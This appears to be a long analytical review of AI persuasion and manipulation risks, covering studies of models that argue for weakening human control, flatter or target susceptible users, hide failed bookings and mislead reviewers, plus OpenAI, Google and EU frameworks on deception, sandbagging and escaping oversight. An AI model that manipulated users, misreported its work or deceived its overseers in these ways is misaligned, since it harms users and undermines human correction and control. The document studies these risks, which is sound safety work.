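A model could also argue for a cause without running a campaign. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small model would do this without being told to persuade. The paper adapted the 600-topic test from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025). A simulated user rejected a claim, and the test checked whether the model argued for it anyway. When claims would weaken human control of AI, such as the claim that we should disregard legal constraints on it, the model argued for them 25 per cent of the time.

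They then trained the model only on non-deceptive arguments about harmless subjects. The figure for weakening control rose to 33 per cent, and the figure for conspiracy theories rose from 23 to 59 per cent. A developer who trains a model to sell better could therefore get one that also argues for things nobody asked it to. However, the users were simulated, and a model that does this is still far from one that plans a campaign.

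### Developers who are also users

Suppose a developer is planning how to test a new model and spends a month discussing the plan with an earlier version of the model. The earlier version praises every draft, perhaps only out of politeness. She becomes steadily more confident in the plan, and at the end of the month she approves the release based on it. Her growing confidence is belief drift, and her approval is an overseer's mistake.

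The usual checks could easily miss this. A company that compares a model's reports with records of the model's own work wouldn't catch a flattering opinion of somebody else's. A standard test for sycophancy is unlikely to include safety plans, and few people are qualified to judge whether praise for one is deserved.

A developer who chats with a model is also more exposed than a paid rater in one respect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can reward only the tricks that work on raters in general. A user reveals a lot about herself in conversation, so a model can learn to treat her differently from other people.

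### Training that singles out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another model played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the first model towards the behaviour that got good ratings, then repeated the process.

In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot acting as a counsellor about a harmful habit they were tempted by. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of the habit. Even when these few made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them while giving everyone else normal advice. It recognised them from their descriptions, which did not have to call them gullible.

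This sort of behaviour is hard to find by testing. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not differ from the original's. At that rate, a test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible ones.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking failed. There, the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead of falsely claiming that the booking had gone through, as it did without the filter.

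When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This doesn't show whether the model intended harm, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

These models are very old, and no real person took part. Later work suggests that the basic problem is real but often milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly on "Love Reactions", a signal of users' approval. The version that gave this signal the most weight began to overuse largely harmless phrases such as "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent.

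In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. In a simulated election, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

The most relevant evidence from real users is Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs got above-average ratings. But when users sent messages that the chatbot had written for them and then regretted it (a typical comment was "it wasn't me"), the conversations got below-average ratings. Ratings seem to discourage harms that users notice before rating, but not most belief drift, which users usually don't notice by then.

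When Williams and colleagues trained models for approval, one learned to flatter people about their politics and another learned to hide a failed booking. The threat that results depends largely on who gives the ratings and what they can't see.

### An honest adviser whom almost everyone follows

The honest adviser would rightly pass any test for manipulation or deception, and everyone who consults it may be better off. The problem appears only in the group. In the jury, for example, following one model made each member more accurate but made the majority less accurate. Making the adviser more honest wouldn't help, and making it less persuasive might not either, since people follow it because it is right.

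Following good advice isn't a loss in itself. Sharma and colleagues separate deference from what they call disempowerment, which requires that people end up with false beliefs, judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A society that relied on an honest adviser might reasonably accept that most people could no longer check its answers, as long as somebody would notice when the adviser was wrong.

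In another of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI adviser can tell her truthfully which species live there and how many jobs the project would bring. But honesty isn't enough if the adviser also leads her to put jobs before wildlife, because it has then replaced her judgement with its own, and no fact could show that its judgement was mistaken. When one adviser does this for nearly everybody, the threat to a society's beliefs overlaps with the threat of AI shaping what people value.

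One threat can make another easier to carry out. An adviser that everyone trusts, for example, would be extremely useful to a propagandist. If its owner later added a hidden instruction to favour a party, the fourth case would turn into the first, with the whole country as its audience.

### The argument for a single measure

Someone could argue that the five threats are really one, because every case above involves a system that influences people. A model that knows more, writes faster and reads its audience better should be better at producing propaganda, fooling an engineer and keeping a lonely user talking. On this view, the threats differ only in who gets hurt, so researchers should measure the underlying ability once and worry about any model that scores highly.

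The argument that one ability underlies all five threats is serious and has some evidence behind it. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models were somewhat more persuasive across hundreds of political issues. Chang and colleagues found that training on harmless persuasion carried over to persuasion about conspiracy theories. A single measure would also be much cheaper than five, especially since a test of AI companions might take a year.

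The best evidence for testing it comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the policy studies rated their support for a proposal, those in the finance studies chose how to split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and those in the health studies rated which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

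The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

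The table shows the share of participants who moved in the direction the cards or the model supported, calculated from the paper's counts. People "strengthened" a view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already leaned towards, and "switched" if they crossed the midpoint.

| Subject and outcome | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
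|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

### Trying more often and succeeding more often

In the policy studies, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of its replies when researchers told it to, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The first version would therefore look more than three times as bad as the second in a test that counted only attempts, but about the same in one that counted only successes.

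Some cues may even be counterproductive. People were less likely to move toward the position the model argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. But the researchers didn't assign individual cues at random. The model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting it, in which case the appeals didn't cause their resistance.

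In the other studies, the instruction to manipulate did raise the share who strengthened their view in finance, and both shares in health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, where they had checked the AI model that did the counting. That model agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57 per cent of harder ones. The finding that attempts don't reliably predict successes therefore rests mostly on one subject and an imperfect count.

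It is still a good reason to measure efficacy and propensity separately, because either figure alone can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A tries to manipulate people in 1 per cent of conversations and succeeds in 20 per cent of those, while model B tries in 30 per cent and succeeds in 2 per cent of those. In 1,000 conversations, A manipulates two people and B manipulates six, although A is ten times as effective when it tries. A may still be the more dangerous model if the two people it manipulates are the engineers who approve its releases.

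### Whether success carries over

Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

The table suggests that some of the difference between health and finance comes from the cards. The instructed model strengthened people's views slightly more often in health than in finance (59 against 49 per cent). Finance looks so much worse because the finance cards hardly worked, while the health cards worked very well. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that people may have found the health cards more convincing because they took the form of reviews from focus groups.

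Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views. These comparisons pool people who read cards with people who talked to the model, so they show that responses to the whole exercise differed by country, but not that the model was more persuasive in one country than in another.

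A bigger obstacle to using these results against the single-ability argument is that the researchers tested only one model. One student who gets 90 per cent in history and 50 per cent in mathematics doesn't disprove the idea that students who are good at one tend to be good at the other. To test the single-ability argument, researchers would have to score perhaps 20 models on several kinds of influence and see whether the same ones came top each time.

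The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer because they compared several models and many ways of arguing. They found no reliable link between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signatures, but there were so few conditions that the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and nearly 0.8 in the second.

The experiments give stronger evidence about how the persuasion worked. In the first, attitudes moved more in conditions where people felt they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but this feeling of learning had no detectable relation to signing the petition (−0.15). The second gave nearly the same correlations. Changing someone's mind and getting them to act seem to depend on different things, even in one short conversation about one petition.

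### What a persuasion test leaves out

The model had a goal in every conversation with a real participant. That matches the threat of propaganda, and King describes the studies as simulations of misuse. We learn much less from the studies about belief drift or an honest adviser, where nobody has chosen which way to move people's beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues included some conversations without a persuasive goal, but with simulated people. When they told the model simply to help someone reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained manipulative cues, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had a covert goal and 64.5 per cent when they also told it to manipulate. The low rate is fairly reassuring about threats and false promises, but flattery was not one of the eight cues they counted, so a chatbot that agreed with everything a user said could have scored zero.

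The studies also left out companionship, effects on groups, and the use of a model to write propaganda for other people to spread. The participants were members of the public rather than overseers who could check logs.

The five threats probably have something in common. A model that can produce relevant arguments quickly has an advantage in several of them, and training a model to win approval can make more than one worse. If researchers found that the same models ranked highest on every kind of influence, a general persuasion test would be a sensible first check, and a model that did badly on it would be a poor tool for a propagandist.

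A low score would be much less reassuring about the other threats. An agreeable chatbot doesn't have to overcome resistance, because its users already believe what it tells them. An agent that blames a failing test on the testing tool can convince a reviewer simply because the reviewer is in a hurry. And the honest adviser could score badly at arguing for assigned positions and still be the only source anyone consults.

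## Where company safety frameworks and EU rules place persuasion

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. How a framework classifies a threat largely determines how the company looks for it. A company that treats persuasion as a dangerous capability measures it before release and may have to hold the model back. One that treats it as a breach of its terms of use looks for offending customers after release, and will probably miss a model that persuades people without any customer asking it to.

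OpenAI has tried both approaches.

### One category for several threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. It rated persuasion according to the kind of human persuader a model could replace at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can match | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
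|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human work, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would be like hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, marketing or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
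| Critical | No human equivalent: it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | It could help someone control nation states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk rating down to Medium or below. If safeguards couldn't bring the rating down to High or below, the company had to stop developing the model, except to make it safer.

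The category also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, so the sample tests varied a lot. Some measured whether political articles changed readers' views, and one had people talk politics over a long period with a digital "friend". Others tested whether a model could persuade OpenAI's own staff to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location, or whether staff would run code in which ChatGPT had hidden a security flaw.

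The framework gave a single rating for the political tests, which concern propaganda, and the staff tests, which come much closer to the threat of AI systems misleading their overseers. In OpenAI's hypothetical scorecard, the model changes political views more than human writers do but doesn't persuade any employee to copy the weights or run the code, and it is rated Medium. A model that wrote unpersuasive political articles but fooled several engineers might also have been rated Medium, though it would need completely different safeguards.

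In the hidden-flaw test, OpenAI planned to instruct ChatGPT to insert the flaws. This is a sensible way to find out what a spy could do with the model, but it can't show whether the model would insert flaws without being told to, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

The High level is also hard to apply. A change agent, someone who changes a whole country, usually has millions of followers as well as good arguments, and a chatbot's arguments don't come with followers. The models that beat elite debaters were clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person in conversation, but we can't tell whether they had reached High, because the framework doesn't define a change agent's persuasive effect in points.

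### Where the parts went in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: there are tests, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
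- Net new: the harm wasn't possible in that form, or at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI also listed "research categories". It studies these because they could contribute to severe harm, but they don't yet have their own thresholds. Persuasion itself is on neither list, though parts of the old persuasion category are listed.

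OpenAI now handles influence operations through its usage policies. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company restricts using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse. Such investigations uncovered the fake Burke institute. They can identify an operator and trace the operator's accounts, which no test of a model could do. But they begin only once a model is in use, so OpenAI can't rely on them to learn in advance that its next model will be far more persuasive than the last.

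Social engineering now appears under "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Tricking people counts there as one step in the model's own attack, so the category excludes a criminal who directs a chatbot to write phishing emails.

The "undermining safeguards" category includes deception, along with a model colluding with the models that are supposed to oversee it and planting weaknesses in safety code. Another research category, "sandbagging", covers models that do worse on tests than they would in real use. Both definitions include a model's propensity as well as its ability, so they fit the threat to overseers much better than the 2023 category did.

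OpenAI has to act on a model's deceptiveness only if the model also rates High or Critical in a tracked category. The company must then show that its safeguards would withstand the deception. Under this rule, a model that was very good at deception but bad at biology, hacking and AI research wouldn't need any extra safeguards. This gap matters less for OpenAI's strongest models, because some of them now meet the condition. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company gave its Astra model a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

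The emotional effects of chatbots remained outside the framework, though OpenAI has studied them, including in a trial with the MIT Media Lab. A study like that may well find a problem, but nothing in the framework would require OpenAI to delay a release because of it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, but that promise is separate from the framework.

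The new arrangement classifies the same conversation differently depending on who initiated it. In 2023, a chatbot talking an engineer into copying a model's weights would have counted as persuasion, whoever was behind it. The 2025 framework treats this as a security problem if a thief wrote the instructions, and as a matter of autonomy or undermined safeguards if the model acted alone. This is an improvement because catching a thief requires different measures from correcting a model.

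### Mowshowitz's objection

OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. The first was that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The company cited its support for state laws on content provenance (records of where a picture or video came from) as an example of its own contribution. The second was that persuasion risks don't fit the framework's criteria. OpenAI linked this to its definition of severe harm but didn't explain where the risks fall short.

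The appeal to society is reasonable for elections, because a software company can't pay for local newspapers or decide who may advertise. But provenance records mostly help against fake pictures and videos, and do very little about a chatbot that openly argues with people in text.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he was "definitely not okay" with the change. He concluded that the only technical ground for it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a framework for catastrophes can leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but he objects that strong persuasion might prevent people from dealing with the harm, because they "would be persuaded not to". An AI at the old Critical level could presumably also convince people that it wasn't at that level, and might convince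 other AI systems too. He thinks the danger starts well below Critical.

OpenAI and Mowshowitz have different threats in mind. OpenAI's reasons, and the measures it took instead, fit influence operations, where someone tries to shift public opinion over weeks or months while journalists, rival parties and investigators can still expose the effort. Mowshowitz is worried about a system that wins over the people who would otherwise expose it, including the company's own staff. He recognises the difference, and describes OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as mundane and reversible.

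OpenAI and Mowshowitz would probably still disagree after sorting this out. OpenAI could reply that a model that deceives its overseers already falls under "undermining safeguards". Mowshowitz could answer that "undermining safeguards" is only a research category, and that it wouldn't cover a government that used an extremely persuasive model on other governments' officials.

They would also disagree about how likely such a model is. The experiments so far are a long way from Critical. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months without anyone correcting them, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that the harm is reversible. But those effects came from single conversations with members of the public, and a system that spoke to the same officials every day could renew the effect before it faded.

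The hardest disagreement to settle would be about when to start testing. OpenAI waits until someone can describe the path to a catastrophe and measure the ability behind it. Mowshowitz thinks the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems. He also regrets that OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, which showed how far a model had come, and a category for "unknown unknowns". Waiting is unusually risky in his scenario because the people who eventually run the test will be reading what the model writes and could be persuaded by it. But testing early takes staff away from looking for other risks, and nobody knows whether the Critical level is possible.

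### Google's separate entries for manipulation and control

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz noted that other companies' frameworks had never included it. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left it out because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. But version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

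A model reaches Google's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google marks the threshold as exploratory and warns that it may change a lot. Still, before releasing a model that had reached it, Google would have to make a written case that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This gives the company a reason to run persuasion experiments on real people, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

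Google shares much of OpenAI's reasoning. It expects manipulation to do harm more slowly than other misuse, and thinks society could defend itself. But it draws a milder conclusion, keeping the threshold while recommending against costly extra security for the model's weights.

The threshold covers changes that happen during people's interactions with the model. Someone who reads an AI-written post on Telegram hasn't interacted with the model, so much of what influence operations do with AI seems to fall outside the threshold. Focusing on conversation makes the threat easier to test, but leaves out the kind of propaganda investigators have caught most often.

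Google lists models that undermine human control separately, under "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. Google then carries out regular assessments that cover its own staff's use of the model. Its misuse rules require a check on safeguards only before an external release. If Google listed manipulation only under misuse, it could overlook a model that misled its engineers for months before any customer saw it.

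There may still be a gap between the two headings. The manipulation experiments use members of the public, and the definition of stealth doesn't mention persuading an overseer. A model that openly argued a tired reviewer into approving something might not look stealthy, and nobody would have misused it. Google could reasonably count this as getting around oversight, but its evaluators would have to think to test for it.

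### The EU's ban on manipulative systems

The European Union regulates manipulation through a ban in Article 5 of its AI Act and a code of practice for the companies that make the most capable models.

The ban applies only when several conditions are all met, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

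The words "or the effect" matter for threats in which nobody wants the change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even where nobody intends to manipulate. It's unclear how this fits with the phrase "purposefully manipulative", and regulators will have to resolve this in actual cases.

Two cases from earlier show how the conditions work. The companion apps' manipulative farewells did change behaviour, but keeping someone on an app for an extra minute or so is hardly significant harm. Eugene Torres changed his behaviour on his chatbot's advice and probably came to serious harm, but his case may not meet the condition on technique, because a court would have to decide whether constant agreement counts as manipulative or deceptive.

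A change in beliefs or values counts as a breach only if it also affects behaviour. The man who lost interest in his friends might meet that condition, but he would struggle to prove significant harm. The honest adviser whom everyone follows uses no forbidden technique.

The ban also allows ordinary persuasion. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports that the European Commission's guidelines treat personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative", as long as it doesn't use the forbidden techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. A campaign that uses AI to choose which true message each voter sees would therefore probably be legal under Article 5.

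### The EU's code of practice

The code resembles a company framework more than a ban. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers that sign it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the code's definition of harmful manipulation, which covers "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, whether the target is a large population or someone who makes high-stakes decisions.

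Decision-makers are a useful addition to the definition, because tests on ordinary voters are weak evidence about them. But the word "strategic" suggests that someone has chosen a goal, so the definition doesn't fit belief drift well.

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It gives the example of a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The definition doesn't require intent, so a model that has learned to sound right to hurried raters could count. The chapter also lists the capability to manipulate separately from the tendency to manipulate, so a developer that follows it closely would measure both.

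The code is more likely to cover slow harms than OpenAI's framework, which tracks only harm that is immediate or beyond repair. The code lists speed and irreversibility as factors that can make a risk more serious, but requires neither. Its examples of risks for developers to consider include threats to public mental health, democratic processes and freedom of information. A developer could therefore include belief drift or the decline of newspapers in its assessment.

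It would have two good excuses not to. First, these subjects are not among the four compulsory risks. Second, a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly ordinary chatbot can praise the hobbyist's physics or could lead people to stop reading a newspaper.

### How persuasion returned to OpenAI's rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the EU code and a Californian law. It restores harmful manipulation to the company's list of risks because the code requires it. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, still omits persuasion.

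OpenAI's definition is narrower than the code's. It mentions distortion of behaviour but not of beliefs, and it omits the code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

The new document has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but only a short paragraph on harmful manipulation. That paragraph calls the company's approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is partly right for influence operations, since their success depends heavily on accounts and audiences that laboratory tests don't include. But monitoring can show how customers use a model without showing what their readers come to believe. Google's experiments also suggest that a company can measure at least the conversational part of manipulation before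 release.

Deception, which falls under loss of control, gets much more attention. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, for example by hiding software flaws that survive an expert's review. In the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory too, but evaluators can at least see from them what to look for.

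OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It cited Astra's hacking ability and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during testing. Neither reason has much to do with persuasion. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version by early December.

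OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave and one of the places it had moved persuasion to. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October version has five core values. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A model that followed this value would be less likely to let users' beliefs drift or to make them want less from their friends. But OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the document, and an aim for a model's behaviour can't stop a release the way a threshold can.

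### Which threats each document covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues reviews evidence for governments and doesn't set rules. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the threats appear in all three. Malicious use includes a section on influence and manipulation. Malfunctions include loss of control, which covers models that deceive their overseers. Systemic risks include the effects of relying on AI, which the report treats as a matter of human autonomy. The report discusses AI companions in at least two chapters.

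In the table, "possible" means that a document's wording could cover the threat but doesn't clearly require anyone to deal with it.

| Document | Disinformation and propaganda | Misleading overseers | Belief drift | Companions and values | Societal epistemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Yes, with four levels | Partly, through tests on staff | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | No, left to usage policies and investigations | Yes, as research categories | No | No, emotional effects studied elsewhere | No |
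| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Yes, but without working tiers | Yes, under loss of control | No | No | No |
| Google, version 3.1 | Partly, where people interact with the model | Yes, under stealth | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Possible, if the techniques and harm qualify | Not its purpose | Possible, if the user's behaviour changes and harm follows | Possible, on the same conditions | No |
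| EU code of practice | Yes, compulsory | Yes, under loss of control | Possible, as a risk to mental health | Possible, as a risk to mental health | Possible, as a risk to society |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, mainly as dependence | Partly, mainly as loss of trust |

None of these documents requires anyone to measure belief drift, changes in what companion users value, or slow damage to societal epistemics. Changes in values get the least attention, because even the documents that mention companions focus on dependence, distress or harmful behaviour. California's and New York's companion laws don't require companies to measure changes in users' values either.

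## How disputes go wrong when the threats are merged

Two people can look at the same evidence on AI persuasion and draw opposite conclusions because they have different threats in mind. Noah Weinberger, a political science student who tests AI models for weaknesses, agreed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that persuasion was "a huge issue for AI" but did not see it "in the same way that some of you might". Weinberger thought the biggest risk in 2025 was a hostile actor, such as a government, using a model for propaganda.

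### Three ways to classify persuasion

The discussion of *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, is a good example. Barnes was fairly confident that powerful persuasion mattered to whether humanity survives advanced AI, but she was unsure whether to treat it as a separate threat, an example of how hard it is to align AI with human goals, or a change in the world that would make other risks worse.

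Persuasion could be a threat in its own right by changing which ideologies survive. Ideologies compete for followers, and those whose followers work hardest to convert others and keep their children loyal tend to grow. At present many children drop their parents' views, and an ideology that gets too many facts wrong is at some disadvantage. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 70 per cent of each generation keep their parents' ideology. After five generations, about 17 per cent of family lines would still have it. If AI tutors and companions raised the figure to 98 per cent, about 90 per cent of family lines would still have it. Parents would also have more reason to keep their children away from other people's AI. In the extreme case, Barnes feared lasting authoritarian rule, or isolated groups unable to cooperate on anything, including dangerous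 technology.

Persuasion is also an example of the alignment problem, because training a model to convince people is much easier than training it to explain things correctly. Feedback on whether a model convinced people is cheap. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour.

On the third view, persuasion matters mainly because it contributes to other dangers. For instance, a public that cannot reason together would handle a new weapon badly, and an AI system could use manipulation to gain power.

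The apparent size of the risk depends on how it is classified. Barnes guessed that persuasion, considered separately from alignment, was about ten times less dangerous than alignment failure. She thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of alignment catastrophes would involve persuasion across a whole society, and that almost all would involve some deception. If the chance of an alignment catastrophe is 10 per cent, the risk from persuasion is 1 per cent when counted separately, 2.5 per cent when it includes alignment catastrophes involving society-wide persuasion, and nearly 10 per cent when it includes those involving any deception. Two readers could correctly take figures almost ten times apart from the same paragraph.

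By the time she published the essay, Barnes thought it focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before AI systems that make their own strategic plans. She thought the bigger risk might come after developers had solved alignment in a narrow sense, if people were still not "philosophically competent" enough to stop persuasion from distorting how they think about their values. That risk is closer to the threats of changing values and damaged societal epistemics than to propaganda.

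The commenters had other threats in mind. One thought Barnes had emphasised exotic possibilities, such as charismatic chatbots, over more ordinary ones. In this commenter's scenario, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective by 2026, without any new kind of technology. Censorship can shape opinion without persuading anyone, because it removes the other side's arguments. The commenter wanted researchers to track the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time, which experiments on how well chatbots argue don't measure.

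Another commenter imagined a superintelligent AI achieving a "soft takeover via persuasion", but explained that this meant dominating culture and the media. The AI could do that without winning an argument with anyone, so we would learn very little about the danger from a test of how often it won arguments.

### Voters who rarely change their minds

The first of four common arguments starts from the evidence on elections:

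1. Political campaigns and propaganda change few votes.
2. AI persuasion will be about as weak.
3. Therefore AI persuasion is a minor risk.

Barnes gives much of the evidence for the first premise. Canvassing in the United States has small effects, if any. The propaganda studies she reviewed found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Simon, Altay and Mercier's sceptical article also supports the premise, though its conclusion was about misinformation rather than every kind of AI influence.

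"Persuasion" in the first premise means changing a stranger's political choice through a campaign or broadcast, but in the conclusion it means any influence an AI system has on anyone. The evidence applies to propaganda, and even there it doesn't show that small effects are harmless, because they can decide a close election.

The conclusion follows only if an AI system that can't shift many voters also can't do serious harm by influencing people in other ways. The engineer who approved bad software is a counterexample. He may be as stubborn about politics as everyone else, but the agent only needed him to accept one false excuse.

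The second premise is also doubtful. Barnes points out that most of the measured interventions were tiny, sometimes a few minutes of television a week. Campaigns have had little time with each person, so a small effect from a leaflet is weak evidence about a companion AI that talks to someone every day. Barnes thinks a better comparison for such an AI might be an opinionated and charismatic husband or wife. But there is little good data on how much people's views change when they marry, so we can't use the comparison to estimate the size of the effect.

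### From some delusions to any belief

The second argument overestimates AI in much the same way that the first underestimates it:

1. Some users have become certain of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.
2. Whatever can do this to some people can do it to nearly anyone, with any belief.
3. Therefore AI can make almost anyone believe anything.

Barnes considered a similar argument before the recent cases of delusional spirals. People with certain brain injuries or illnesses can be sure of something despite overwhelming evidence against it, for example that impostors have replaced their family. This shows that minds can hold extreme convictions. But Barnes observed that it seems much harder to make someone that sure of a belief you choose than to cause one of the delusions that damaged brains tend to fall into.

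The chatbot cases have the same gap. Nobody had decided that Eugene Torres should believe he lived in a false universe. These cases are evidence of belief drift, in which a chatbot strengthens beliefs that the user helped to invent. The word "persuasion" is also used for propaganda, which plants a belief that somebody else has chosen. The cases would support a conclusion about propaganda only if an operator could steer the drift towards a chosen belief.

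The claim that anyone is vulnerable also needs support. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, and leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, so there is about one documented case per 2.3 million users. Most cases surely go unrecorded, but even a thousand times as many would be one user in 2,300. That would be a lot of suffering, but it wouldn't show that the other 2,299 are equally vulnerable.

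Barnes also suggests a defense of part of the argument. Beliefs about whom to trust may be unusually easy to manipulate, which could help explain cults. A chatbot that became someone's most trusted source could later persuade them of particular claims. This is plausible, but researchers would have to test it separately, for example by checking whether people who trust a chatbot on everything else also accept false claims that contradict what they already believe.

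*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes a much more careful case for studying influence. The speaker cites reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs as a reason for urgency, but acknowledges that our understanding of the causes is "still quite immature". A separate reason is that influence over people could be a step towards other dangers, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of human control.

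Harm to vulnerable users and manipulation of a developer's staff are both good reasons for research, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. A model could make a lonely user's delusion worse by agreeing with him and still be unable to talk a security engineer into copying its weights.

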